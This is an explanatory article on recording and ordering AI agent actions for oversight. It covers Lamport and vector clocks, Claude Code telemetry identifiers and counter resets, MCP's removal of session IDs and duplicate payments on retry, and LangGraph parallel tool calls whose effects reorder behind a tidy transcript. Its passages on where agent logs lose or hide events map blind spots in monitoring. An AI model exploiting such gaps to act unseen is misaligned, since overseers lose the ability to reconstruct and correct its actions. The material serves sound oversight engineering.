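# Tracking the order of an AI agent's actions: session identifiers, sequence numbers, and the detection of loops and out-of-order steps

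## What an agent run is, and how its events are put in order

An AI agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with software that carries out the actions specified in that text, such as reading a file, running a command or changing a record in a database. Developers, operators and accident investigators who oversee agents rely mostly on this software's records to establish which actions belonged to one piece of work, in what order the actions took effect, and whether the agent was making progress or repeating itself. Computer scientists have worked on the problem of order since the 1970s for systems in which several machines exchange messages, and an agent with its tools is a system of that kind.

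### The agent's cycle

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the user's request until the agent stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software puts the user's request in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request to execute a program with given arguments, for instance to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software executes the program, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the software behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

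A step is one pass through the cycle, consisting of a model call and the resulting tool calls. The two companies use the word "turn" differently, which can mislead anyone who compares their logs. Anthropic uses it for a single step, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

The harness is the software around the model that calls it, executes its tool calls and returns the results. The transcript is the message history the model works from, including prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. In Codex, every tool call carries an identifier, and the harness puts the same identifier on the output, so a reader can match each result with its request. Each new prompt also begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and as long as that holds, the transcript grows only at the end.

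The transcript has two weaknesses as a record of what happened, though. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction, and the history given to the model no longer contains every earlier action. Even a complete transcript contains only what the tools returned and what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

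An agent can also start other agents, usually through a tool call. *Architecture & Internals*, a third-party description of Anthropic's agent software, explains that each of these subagents runs its own cycle with a fresh context, that the software stores its transcript in a separate file, and that the parent agent receives only its final message. The parent's transcript may therefore contain one call and one result even if the subagent made thirty changes. Several subagents can run at once. To recover the whole run, an overseer has to merge several files, and an entry's position in one file doesn't show whether it came before or after an entry in another.

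### Why a list of actions is not enough

Suppose the record of a run lists two actions, "back up the database" and "delete the database", but not their order. An overseer cannot tell from this record whether the agent did routine maintenance or destroyed the data. If the backup finished first, the operator can restore the data. If the deletion came first, the backup program copied an empty database, and if it overwrote the previous backup, the last good copy is gone too. The deletion may also have begun while the backup was still running, leaving only a partial copy. The actions and their arguments are the same in all three cases, and both tools may have reported success each time.

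The same gap exists when an overseer looks only at the end of a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, points out that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls were justified or where in the run a failure began. The survey proposes representing a run as a graph, with the agent's inputs, outputs and actions as nodes and the relations between them as links.

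A numbered list is enough to order the events of the simplest agents. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, defines the record of a run as a finite sequence of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. Call *i* precedes call *j* exactly when *i* < *j*. This is a total order, meaning that of any two calls, one comes first. It matches the order of events in the world if the harness waits for each call to finish before starting the next and no tool leaves work running in the background.

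Many harnesses do not wait for one tool call to finish before starting the next. A model can issue several calls in one step, and toolkits such as Strands Agents let developers run them in parallel. The order in which the model issued the calls (the issuance order) can then differ from the order in which they changed the outside world (the effect order). If a model issues the backup and the deletion together, whether the data survives depends on which program is faster. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several concurrent operations finishes first.

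### Timestamps and counters

Recording the time of day beside each event is enough to order events on one machine with a well-behaved clock. It is less reliable across machines, because their quartz crystals run at slightly different rates and their clocks drift apart (Kessler, *Time and State in Distributed Systems*, Linköping University). *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) puts the rate error of a typical crystal clock at no more than one part in a million, or about 0.09 seconds a day. Two clocks that err in opposite directions can therefore differ by almost 0.2 seconds after a day without correction, while software can issue a deletion a few thousandths of a second after a backup. If the storage server stamps the end of the backup 12:00:00.15 and the database server stamps the deletion 12:00:00.10, it is impossible to tell from these times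 which came first.

Timestamps are not worthless, however, and Lamport worked out how good the clocks have to be. Let ε be the largest difference between any two clocks, κ the largest error in their rates, and μ a time shorter than any message takes to pass from one machine to another. If

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

and nobody ever sets a clock back, then an event that influenced another event on a different machine always has the earlier timestamp. In plain terms, the clocks must agree more closely than the fastest message could travel. Two events with no message between them can still be closer together than the error of the clocks, and in that case their timestamps leave the order open.

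Events can instead be ordered without using time, by a single counter that numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on as it receives them. Claude Code attaches a counter of this kind to its telemetry events. No two events share a number, and a gap in the numbers suggests that a record is missing. The numbers give the order in which events reached the counter, which can differ from the order in which the requests were made. Lamport showed this with an example that also applies to agents. Suppose one agent sends a backup request to a central tool executor, then messages a second agent that it may go ahead with the deletion. The second agent then sends a deletion request. If the network delays the backup request, the deletion request arrives first and gets the lower number, even though the second agent would not have sent it without the first agent's message, which followed the backup request.

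Moving the counter to where the harness issues the calls does not help either. The backup then gets number 1 and the deletion number 2, even if the backup takes ten minutes and the deletion takes a hundredth of a second. To learn the effect order, an overseer needs a record from where the effect occurs, in this case the database.

### Happened-before and Lamport's clocks

Lamport began from what the participants in a system can observe. He treated each participant as a process whose own events form a sequence, and counted the sending and the receipt of a message as events. The relation "happened before", written *a* → *b*, is then the smallest relation that satisfies three conditions:

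- if *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*;
- if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that message, then *a* → *b*;
- if *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. No chain of messages leads from either event to the other, so neither could have influenced the other, though they may have taken place at different times. Happened-before is therefore a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered. If one event happened before another, it could have influenced the later event but did not necessarily do so. For example, if an agent receives a warning and ignores it, the warning still happened before whatever the agent did next.

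To number events, Lamport gave every process a counter and two rules. A process increases its counter between any two successive events. When it sends a message, it attaches its current number, and the receiving process sets its own counter at least as high as it already was and higher than the attached number. The receiver usually follows both rules by taking the larger of its own counter and the attached number, then adding one. The rules guarantee that if *a* → *b*, then *a* has a lower number than *b*, which Lamport called the clock condition.

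Suppose an agent's counter is at 4 and a tool server's counter is at 9 because the server has been handling other work. The agent sends a tool call and numbers that event 5. When the server receives the call, it takes the larger of 9 and 5 and adds one, so the receipt is numbered 10. The server sends its answer at 11. The agent then takes the larger of 5 and 11 and adds one, so it receives the answer at 12. The four events are numbered 5, 10, 11 and 12, which rise in causal order even though the two counters started far apart.

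The guarantee does not work in reverse, so a lower number is no evidence that an event happened earlier. The server's last event before receiving the call has the number 9, and the agent's sending of the call has the number 5, yet the server may have finished event 9 an hour before the agent sent anything. No message passed between the two events, so they are concurrent. No other choice of numbers would fix this. If a lower number always meant that one event happened before another, concurrent events would have to share a number. But the agent's sending of the call is concurrent with both the server's eighth event and its ninth, and those two need different numbers because one happened before the other.

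Engineers often sort a log by Lamport number and break ties by a fixed ranking of the machines. This gives a total order, which lets every machine process the same requests in the same sequence. Lamport observed that this order is partly arbitrary, because different clocks that obey the same rules can produce different orders, and that only the partial order follows from the events themselves. An overseer reading the log will always see the deletion above or below the backup, even when the system contains no information about which came first.

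### Vector clocks

To tell concurrent events from ordered ones, each participant can replace its single counter with a vector clock, which is a row of counters, one for every participant. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a participant adds one to its own entry at every event and attaches the entire row to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it adds one to its own entry and, for each of the others, keeps the larger of its own value and the one in the message. Each entry counts how many of that participant's events could have influenced the current one.

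Here is the same exchange with both kinds of clock, assuming the agent and the server had no earlier contact and each had counted its own events from zero.

| Event | Lamport number | Vector clock (agent, server) |
|---|---|---|
| Server's last event before the call | 9 | (0, 9) |
| Agent sends the call | 5 | (5, 0) |
| Server receives the call | 10 | (5, 10) |
| Server sends the answer | 11 | (5, 11) |
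| Agent receives the answer | 12 | (6, 11) |

One event happened before another if every entry in its row is less than or equal to the matching entry in the other event's row, and the rows are not identical. The rows (5, 0) and (5, 10) meet this condition, so the call was sent before it was received. The rows (5, 0) and (0, 9) fail it in both directions, since 5 is greater than 0 and 9 is greater than 0. Those two events are therefore concurrent, which their Lamport numbers, 5 and 9, did not show.

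The difference matters for judging an agent's decisions as well as for reconstructing them. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, a preprint that applies vector clocks to language-model agents, Bollig (2026) constructs a case in which one agent tests a software patch and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass and the report reaches the committer. A later test fails, but the committer merges the patch while that report is still in transit. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure appears before the merge, so the committer seems to have ignored it. Suppose the pass and its report are the testing agent's first two events and the failure is its third. The committer's vector clock entry for the testing agent is then 2 when it decides to merge, which shows that it could not have known about the failure. The vector clock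 did not prevent the mistaken merge, but it helps the operator trace the fault to the rule that allowed a merge while testing continued.

The rows in vector clocks grow with the number of participants, and every participant has to pass its row along. Bollig notes that a monitor can save space by keeping entries only for the participants its rules mention.

Influence that travels outside the recorded messages is a harder problem for oversight. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system has no record of the call and may well put the second request first. Vector clocks also miss the call and would class the two requests as concurrent. Agents have many such channels. A person can read one agent's output and type an instruction to another, or one agent can write a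 file that another opens, and no logical clock connects the two unless the file system takes part in the scheme. Closely synchronized physical clocks help here because they do not depend on a record of the message.

### Three meanings of "out of order"

People who oversee agents use "out of order" for largely unrelated faults. In the mildest, only the records are out of order. For example, a backup may finish before a deletion begins, but the message reporting the deletion reaches the log first. Bollig allows for this between agents, whose reports may reach another agent in a different order from the events they describe. If each source numbered its own records, a program can sort them afterwards.

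Effects that happen out of order are more serious. For example, the model may ask for a backup and then a deletion, but the deletion takes effect first. Sorting the records does not undo the loss, and if they are numbered only by the order in which the model made the requests, sorting hides the fact that the deletion happened first.

An agent can also take steps that break a required order, even when the log is accurate. Suppose a rule requires a backup before any deletion, but the agent requests the deletion first. If the database then executes the deletion first and the log lists it first, the log matches what happened, but the run breaks the rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) expresses such rules formally with a predicate named *Before*, under which a call may depend only on the outputs of earlier calls. Its example is a call that requires previous authentication.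 A run can violate a required order only if a written rule specifies that order, and a list of required calls may not do so. In an illustrative test for a customer-service agent, Anthropic lists an identity check, a refund and a confirmation as required calls, but does not state whether a refund issued before the identity check would fail.

These faults can also be mistaken for one another. A checker that reads records in order of arrival will report a broken rule when the only problem was a slow network. If it reads a transcript that lists parallel calls in the correct order, it can pass a run in which the deletion actually happened before the backup.

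### Loops and useful repetition

Engineers call the agent's normal cycle "the agent loop", but the loop that worries an overseer is a stretch of a run in which the agent keeps repeating the same action or short series of actions. The repeats don't have to be consecutive. An agent that changes a line of code, sees a test fail, changes the line back, sees another test fail and starts over is also in a loop. The normal cycle doesn't prevent this, because it ends when the model stops calling tools, and a model can keep calling them.

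Some tasks require repetition. An agent that has started a long backup may poll, which means asking at intervals whether the backup has finished. Suppose it asks ten times, and receives "in progress" nine times and then "finished". If a repeat is a tool call with the same arguments and the same result as an earlier one in the run, eight of those ten calls are repeats, and all of them were sensible. Another agent looks nine times for a file in a folder that nobody is changing, and gets "not found" each time. This run also contains eight repeats, but no one is going to create the file, whereas the backup was moving towards completion outside the run. Repetition lacks progress when neither the agent's information nor the state of the world is changing, and the agent has no reason to expect a change. Judging whether the agent has such a reason takes some knowledge of the tool, as well as a count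 of repeats.

Retrying a failed call is usually sensible as well, such as after a brief network fault, but it carries a risk that polling does not. If an agent requests a payment and gets no answer, either the request never arrived or the server made the payment and the answer was lost. The agent's record is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it whether a second attempt would complete the payment or pay twice.

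Deciding whether an agent is stuck also requires an ordinary clock. Lamport remarked that without physical time there is no way to distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing between events. The same is true of an agent that waits. A logical clock can give the same numbers to ten status checks made over an hour, which are reasonable for a large backup, and to ten made within a second, which suggest that something is wrong.

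## Claude Code's telemetry: grouping and ordering the events of a session

Claude Code can send telemetry, a stream of event records, to a log store chosen by the user or the user's organization. The stream is off by default and follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. The events carry a counter, one of several identifiers that an overseer can use to reconstruct a session. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop application, exports similar events with the same kind of counter.

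### The identifiers on each event

An event is a record of a single occurrence, such as a user submitting a prompt or a tool finishing. Anthropic documents several identifiers for these events, each with a different purpose.

| Identifier | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| `session.id` | Which session does the event belong to? |
| `prompt.id` | Which prompt set off this activity? |
| `workflow.run_id` | Which scripted workflow of several agents does the event belong to? |
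| `tool_use_id` | Which permission decision goes with which tool result? |
| `request_id` | Which request to the model is this? |
| `event.sequence` | In what order did this process log its events? |

A session can contain many prompts and last for days, so `prompt.id` is the closest identifier for a single run. Claude Code gives every event from one prompt until the next the same `prompt.id`. By that definition, if a subagent is still working in the background when the user types a new prompt, its later events would get the new prompt's ID even though the old prompt caused them. If a workflow script started the agents, `workflow.run_id` avoids this problem because it stays the same for all agents the script starts and any agents they start in turn.

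Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event when a user or a rule allows or refuses a tool call, and a `tool_result` event when the tool finishes. Both events for a call have the same `tool_use_id`. A refused call leaves a decision without a result. An approved call can do the same if the program crashes while the tool is running, and then the overseer has to look outside the log to find out whether the tool changed anything.

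The API, the service through which Claude Code reaches the model, issues the `request_id`. A request that times out may never receive one, so Claude Code also creates a `client_request_id` before sending. Several of these identifiers match fields in the transcript that Claude Code stores on disk, so an overseer can use them to look up what the model wrote around a given event. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format can change with any release. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so an investigator who starts late may have only the telemetry.

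### Where the counter starts again

The counter is kept per process (one running copy of the program), not per session. It starts at 0 when the process starts and rises until the process ends. The command `/clear`, which starts a fresh conversation, gives the process a new `session.id` but doesn't reset the counter. When a user resumes an old session, a new process starts the counter again at 0, but the session keeps its identifier unless the user chooses to fork it into a new session. Cowork's counter also starts over under the old `session.id` when a session resumes, which according to Anthropic can happen after the task has sat idle or the desktop application has restarted.

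Suppose a session logs events numbered 0 to 41 on Monday and stops. The user resumes it on Tuesday, and it logs events numbered 0 to 10. The log store then holds 53 events under one session identifier, and the numbers 0 to 10 each occur twice. The agent finished a backup at event 30 on Monday and deleted the database at event 6 on Tuesday. The table shows where four events fall in a list of all 53.

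| Event | Counter | Place when sorted by counter alone | Place when sorted by timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup finishes, Monday | 30 | 42nd | 31st |
| Last event on Monday | 41 | 53rd | 42nd |
| Deletion finishes, Tuesday | 6 | 13th or 14th | 49th |
| Last event on Tuesday | 10 | 21st or 22nd | 53rd |

If the events are sorted by counter alone, the deletion appears long before the backup, and an overseer would conclude that the backup program had copied an empty database. Monday's final event also appears to be the end of the session. A worse problem can arise if a log store's designer assumed that the session identifier and counter together make a unique key. The store may discard Tuesday's events as duplicates or overwrite Monday's events with them, and keep only 42 of the 53 events.

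Anthropic's documented rule is to sort by `event.timestamp` first and to use `event.sequence` only for events with the same timestamp, which can happen when two tools finish very close together. In the example, this puts all of Monday's events before Tuesday's.

The rule depends on the computer's clock, though. If the clock moves back two seconds between events 20 and 21 of one process, event 21 may get the earlier timestamp, and the rule will put it first despite its higher counter value. An analyst who suspects this can divide the log into processes, order the events in each process by counter, and use the timestamps only to order the processes. A drop in the counter to 0 usually marks where a new process begins. Claude Code also exports a session count labeled "fresh", "resume" or "continue", which helps confirm a restart.

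Sorting the events correctly gives the order in which Claude Code logged them, which can differ from the order in which the tools started. Claude Code logs a tool result when the tool finishes, so if a model requests a long backup and a short deletion together, the deletion's result comes first. The event also includes the tool's duration, and subtracting it from the timestamp gives an approximate start time, which is enough to show that the two calls overlapped.

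### When a gap means a missing event

A gap is strong evidence of a missing record only if the overseer has every event from the process. Suppose a process logs events 0 to 41, the user types `/clear`, and the next event is 42. A search for the new session returns a list that begins at 42. Nothing is missing, because the first 42 events are under the old session identifier. If the user later resumes the old session, its list can contain numbers from two processes, and the overseer has to check each process's numbers separately.

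Filtering has a similar effect. If an organization stores only tool results and discards the events for model requests, most of the numbers will be missing. Anthropic describes the counter as a means of ordering events, so an overseer who wants to use it to detect lost events should first check how an undisturbed session appears in the log store. If sessions normally arrive with every number present, and one arrives with 0 to 41 but no 17, something probably went wrong between the agent and the store.

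An unbroken sequence is weaker evidence that no events were lost, because many losses leave no gap. Claude Code collects events in memory and by default exports them every five seconds. If the operating system kills the process, any events not yet exported are lost, according to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the software. In the example, a crash on Monday could destroy events 39, 40 and 41. The log store would then hold events 0 to 38 from Monday and 0 to 10 from Tuesday. Neither series would have a gap, even though the last three events before the crash were missing.

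If the export fails, an entire session can be missing from the log. When the log store is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent keeps working and by default reports no error to the surrounding application. An overseer can catch this only by comparing the log with another source, such as the company's bill for model use or the database that the agent changed. Signed logs make gap detection more rigorous, but they too require outside evidence of where the log should end.

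### What the default settings leave out

By default, Claude Code sends the log store little of a session's content. A `tool_result` event contains the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output in bytes, but not the arguments or the output themselves. An overseer may therefore learn that Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, succeeded after 300 milliseconds, but not whether the command backed up a database or deleted it. Claude Code also replaces the text of prompts and replies with a placeholder. Tools on servers that the user has set up all appear under the name `mcp_tool`.

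Loops are hard to recognize in the log because it omits the arguments and results of tool calls, which an overseer needs to identify repeats. Matching sizes only hint at a repeat, since searches for two different five-letter words have inputs of the same size.

Administrators can turn on the missing parts separately. The setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds arguments and error messages to the events, but Claude Code cuts each value after 512 characters and limits the total to about 4,000, so two long scripts that differ only near the end would still look alike. Tool output needs another setting and appears in the traces, not in these events. Claude Code records it only for successful calls to certain tools. Cowork has its own controls. Current versions export no prompts, replies or tool arguments unless an administrator turns this on, but some older versions exported them by default, so two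 computers in one company may produce different records.

The defaults protect privacy, since prompts and tool outputs can contain passwords, customer records or unpublished code. An organization has to decide whether it is willing to store a second copy of this material. The tool arguments matter most for an investigation, because without them an overseer can order the events perfectly and still not know what the agent did.

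The ordinary events also omit failed requests to the model if a retry succeeds. Claude Code retries failed requests automatically, up to ten times by default, and logs one error event only after it gives up. A session may therefore seem to pause for a minute for no reason. Tracing, a separate function that is also off by default, records each attempt.

### Following a run through subagents

A flat list of events does not directly show which agent started which. OpenTelemetry handles this with traces. A trace is the tree of timed operations that one request caused, and each operation is called a span. Every span has its own identifier, a start, an end and the identifier of its trace. Every span except the root also has the identifier of the span above it.

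In Claude Code, each prompt starts a root span, and the model requests and tool calls become its children. When the agent calls the tool that starts a subagent, the subagent's own requests and tool calls nest under that tool call. A run in which a subagent backs up a database has a tree like this one:

- `claude_code.interaction`: the user's prompt
  - `claude_code.llm_request`: the model asks for a subagent
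  - `claude_code.tool`: the call that starts the subagent
    - `claude_code.llm_request`: the subagent's model asks for a backup
    - `claude_code.tool`: the backup
      - `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`: the wait for permission
      - `claude_code.tool.execution`: the backup program runs
    - `claude_code.llm_request`: the subagent writes its report
  - `claude_code.llm_request`: the main agent replies to the user

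The trace contains the subagent's steps, which are not in the parent agent's transcript. If several subagents run at once, each has its own branch.

Spans also provide more information than the counter about the order of effects. If the backup's execution span ends before the deletion's begins, the backup finished first, provided that the same clock timed both and neither tool left work running in the background. If the spans overlap, their times don't establish the order. The permission wait has a separate span, which helps because a tool call may last ten minutes while the user is away, even though the program runs for only a second.

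Because every prompt starts a new root span, a session of ten prompts produces ten traces, and the overseer needs `session.id` to group them. OpenTelemetry has a general attribute for this, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, so that tools from different companies can label conversations the same way. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines it as the identifier of a conversation, session or thread, which should be recorded on the span for an agent's invocation whenever it is available. The conventions also name the main operations: `create_agent` for setting up an agent, `invoke_agent` for running one, and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The kind of span used for an agent depends on whether it runs on someone else's servers or in the same process as its caller.

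These names are provisional. OpenTelemetry gives the agent conventions the status "Development" and says existing software should keep producing the version it already uses unless the operator opts into the newer one. Two agents in one company can therefore describe the same kind of action with different attributes. According to Anthropic, the attribute for tokens written to a cache has already been renamed. Claude Code's tracing is in beta and uses its own span names, such as `claude_code.tool`. An overseer who wants a single view across products has to maintain a translation table and check it after every update.

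### The traceparent header

A trace can continue in another program only if that program receives the trace's identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has specified a header called `traceparent` that contains this identifier and the identifier of the span that made the call. The receiving program starts its own span with the same trace identifier and records the calling span as its parent. This link doesn't depend on comparing clocks, so the trace preserves one part of the happened-before relation even if the two machines' clocks differ.

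When tracing is on, Claude Code passes this value to the shell commands it runs, through an environment variable named `TRACEPARENT`. A deployment script that supports OpenTelemetry can then appear as a branch under the tool call that ran it. Claude Code also sends the value as a header in its HTTP requests to tool servers and in model requests that go directly to Anthropic. An application that embeds Claude Code can pass in its own trace, and the agent's entire run then becomes a branch of that trace.

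The chain breaks at any program that ignores the value. It can also break when a company routes its model requests through its own proxy, a server that passes requests along. Because some proxies reject headers they don't recognize, Claude Code by default then stops sending `traceparent` to both the model and the tool servers, and shell commands stop receiving the variable. An administrator can reverse this with one setting. Until then, the company gets shorter traces than a developer who connects directly.

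### Why MCP dropped its sessions

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between an agent's software and the servers that offer tools. A revision dated 28 July 2026 changed what those servers can use to group an agent's calls. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reported that the final specification came out that day.

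Under the previous revision, a client first had to exchange greetings with the server, which could then choose whether to issue a session identifier (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). If it did, the client had to include the identifier in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of each later request. The new revision removed both the greeting and the identifier. Each request now contains everything the server needs to handle it, so any server in a group can answer.

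The main reason was scale. A popular service spreads its traffic over many servers with a load balancer, which sends each request to whichever machine is free. That fails if only one machine stores the session. Hefner and Roth (2025) describe the workarounds as complex and fragile in *Make MCP Stateless*, their proposal for removing the greeting, and add that the session is lost if its machine fails.

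Sessions also had no agreed meaning. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit. Web clients typically opened one for each page load. A server could not determine whether a session corresponded to a conversation, a single action or a week of unrelated work. A single session also could not suit every kind of stored information. For example, several subagents shopping for one customer should share a cart but use separate browsers, and a shared session would make them share both.

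The replacement is a handle, an identifier that the server returns from one tool call and the model passes as an argument to later ones. A shopping server returns a `basket_id`, and the agent includes it whenever it adds an item. To find out how many servers the change would affect, Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them the application did not refer to the session identifier, and 2.5% used it to store application data. The sample provides little information about large private services, where the identifier may matter more.

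### What overseers lost with the session identifier

Some operators had used the identifier to track activity. *Stateless*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a talk by two MCP maintainers, reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, at first ran its MCP service without sessions. This worked well, except that staff could not tell which clients were making which calls. The company then began using session identifiers for its analytics, an option the new revision removes.

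Request identifiers cannot replace the session identifier. Under the old rules, a client could not use the same request identifier twice in a session, so the session and request identifiers together identified a single request. Now a client only has to avoid reusing the identifier of a request that is still waiting for an answer. The official software libraries count upward separately for each client, so a server with a hundred clients may receive a hundred requests numbered 1. The new revision asks clients to name their software on every request, but this doesn't distinguish two runs of the same program.

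Alexander recommends grouping calls by the authenticated user or by an identifier sent with each request. Grouping by user merges all of that user's runs, including concurrent ones. Handles also let a server list every call that touched a particular basket, but that list may include calls from several agents.

Trace context is the better substitute for the session identifier when following a run. The revision documents `traceparent` and two related keys as part of a request's metadata, so they also work for tool servers that run as local processes and have no HTTP headers. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a tool call can then appear in one tree from the agent's software through the tool server to whatever that server calls. This would improve on the old identifier for clients such as ChatGPT, which gave every call its own session. But it works only where both sides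 support tracing, and an operator who removes sessions without adding it will have less information than before. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that teams which leave oversight until later may end up with a system that grows easily and "audits poorly".

### How one payment becomes two

The revision also changed what happens when a connection breaks. Under the earlier rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), a server was not supposed to treat a lost connection as a cancellation. It could number the messages in its reply, and the client could reconnect, give the number of the last message it had received, and ask for the rest. The client could then learn the outcome of a call without repeating it, but only if the server supported this feature.

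Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires the server to treat a closed reply stream as a cancellation and asks it to stop work "as soon as practical". The client can no longer collect the rest of the reply and, according to the protocol's list of changes, must send the request again under a new identifier. Hefner and Roth justify removing this option on the same grounds as the rest of the redesign, because a server that lets clients resume a reply has to remember each request after its connection fails.

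Suppose an agent asks a tool server to pay an invoice of $200:

1. The harness sends the payment as request 7.
2. The server makes the payment.
3. The connection breaks before the answer reaches the harness.
4. The server treats the break as a cancellation, but there is no work left to stop.
5. The harness sends the same payment as request 8.
6. The server, or another machine in the group, pays the invoice again.

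The customer has paid $400 even though every participant followed the protocol. The server's log contains two valid requests with different identifiers. If the harness sent the second request without involving the model, the transcript contains only one tool call and one successful result, so an overseer who reads only the transcript has no reason to suspect a second payment.

MCP offers tasks for work that has to survive a broken connection. The server returns a task handle, which the client can use to request the result later. If the connection breaks before the handle arrives, the client still can't determine whether the server has started the work.

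An idempotency key can prevent the second payment. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the key is a value shared by every attempt at one intended action. The harness creates the key before request 7 and could send it as an ordinary tool argument. Before paying, the server stores the key in a table and marks the payment as in progress. After paying, it stores the result beside the key. When request 8 arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without paying again. If the first payment is still in progress, the server sends the client a message to wait.

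All the machines behind the load balancer have to share the table, so the service still needs shared storage even though the protocol no longer does. Checking for the key and storing it must be one indivisible operation, or two requests that arrive together could both find the key missing. If the server crashes after the payment but before storing the result, the key stays marked as in progress, with no record of the outcome. If an outside company handles the payment, the server can pass it the same key and ask what happened, provided that the company supports such keys.

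A key computed from the amount and the recipient would block a customer who wants to make the same payment twice. A key tied to the `tool_use_id` covers the harness's own retries, but if the model receives an error and requests the payment again, the new call has a new identifier and the server would pay twice. For an invoice, the invoice number is safer because it stays the same however many times the agent tries. The server also has to keep the keys long enough. If it deletes them after one day and a user resumes a stalled session after two, it will treat a repeated payment as new.

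A client can send a request twice even if the connection never breaks. When a tool server needs more information, such as a user's confirmation, it now returns a question, and the client repeats the original request with the answer under a new identifier. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the developer's code determines whether the second request repeats the work. A server that reserves a hotel room before asking for confirmation may reserve another one when the answer arrives.

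An idempotency key also helps an overseer if the server logs it. Requests with the same key are attempts at one action, and the server treats requests with different keys as separate actions. The overseer still has to check the account to find out how many payments took place.

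## LangGraph's parallel tool calls: effects out of order behind an orderly transcript

LangGraph is an open-source framework for building agents, made by the company LangChain. Its standard component for executing tool calls, ToolNode, starts all the calls in a step together. The calls can then take effect in a different order from the one in which the model issued them, while the transcript still lists them in the order issued. Khan (2026) demonstrated this on the released software in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a paper mostly about agents acting on stale data.

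### How ToolNode executes a batch

A model batches tool calls when it issues several in one step. *W&D* (2026), which describes a design for research agents, explains that batching shortens the agent's wait because the tools run at the same time, and that the agent needs fewer model calls and tokens to finish the task. Ten web searches can run together safely because no search changes what another finds. But when tools write data, race conditions are among the main obstacles to stable systems, according to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use many tools.

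According to Khan, ToolNode hands the batch to `asyncio.gather`, a function in Python's standard library. The process then goes as follows:

1. The model returns a reply that contains several calls in a certain order.
2. `gather` starts a coroutine for each call. A coroutine is a piece of a program that can pause while it waits, for instance for a database to answer, so that other pieces can run in the meantime.
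3. Each call changes the outside world when its own work gets that far, whatever the other calls are doing.
4. Once all the calls have finished, `gather` returns a list of results in the order of the requests.
5. ToolNode returns the results to the transcript in that order.

Sorting the results lets programmers match each result with its request by position, but the sorted list no longer records which call finished first.

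Khan cites issue 6624 in LangGraph's tracker for the parallel execution, and LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page confirms it. According to the same page, `create_agent`, the function LangChain recommends for ordinary agents, uses ToolNode internally, so a developer can get parallel execution without choosing it. LangChain's *ToolNode* page for JavaScript describes the same behavior. Khan also cites issue 861, in which a user of the JavaScript version asked for a way to execute tools sequentially. As of September 2026, the Python reference listed hooks for wrapping a tool call in custom code, but no setting for sequential execution.

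### Five calls and their effect order

Khan's example is the launch of a service with a new database. The model issues five calls in one step: create the database, run the migrations (scripts that set up its tables), seed it with reference data, build a search index and enable live traffic. This table gives invented durations for the calls. All five start at time zero, so sorting them by duration gives the effect order.

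| Call | Place in issuance order | Duration (seconds) | Place in effect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create database | 1 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Run migrations | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Seed data | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Build index | 4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Enable live traffic | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Users reach the service 2.5 seconds before the database exists and 4.5 seconds before the index is ready. But the transcript lists database creation first and live traffic last, with a result for each.

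The calculation assumes that every call succeeds and that each effect occurs when its call finishes. With real tools, the migrations would probably fail because the database would not exist yet, and the error would appear in the transcript. Batches in which every call can succeed in any order, such as a backup and a deletion, are more dangerous because no error appears. The model works from the same transcript as the overseer, so it may assure the user that the data is safe even if the deletion ran first.

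### What three models did

Khan gave this task to three models with a prompt that described the job and the tools but did not ask for parallel calls. The real ToolNode from LangGraph 1.2.5 executed the calls, but the tools were stand-ins that waited for a set time and touched no database. When a model batched calls, it listed them in the correct order.

| Model | Steps with several calls | Steps with reordered effects |
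|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| llama-3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 30 | 0 |

The Claude model also issued one call at a time under a second prompt, which makes 60 steps without a batch.

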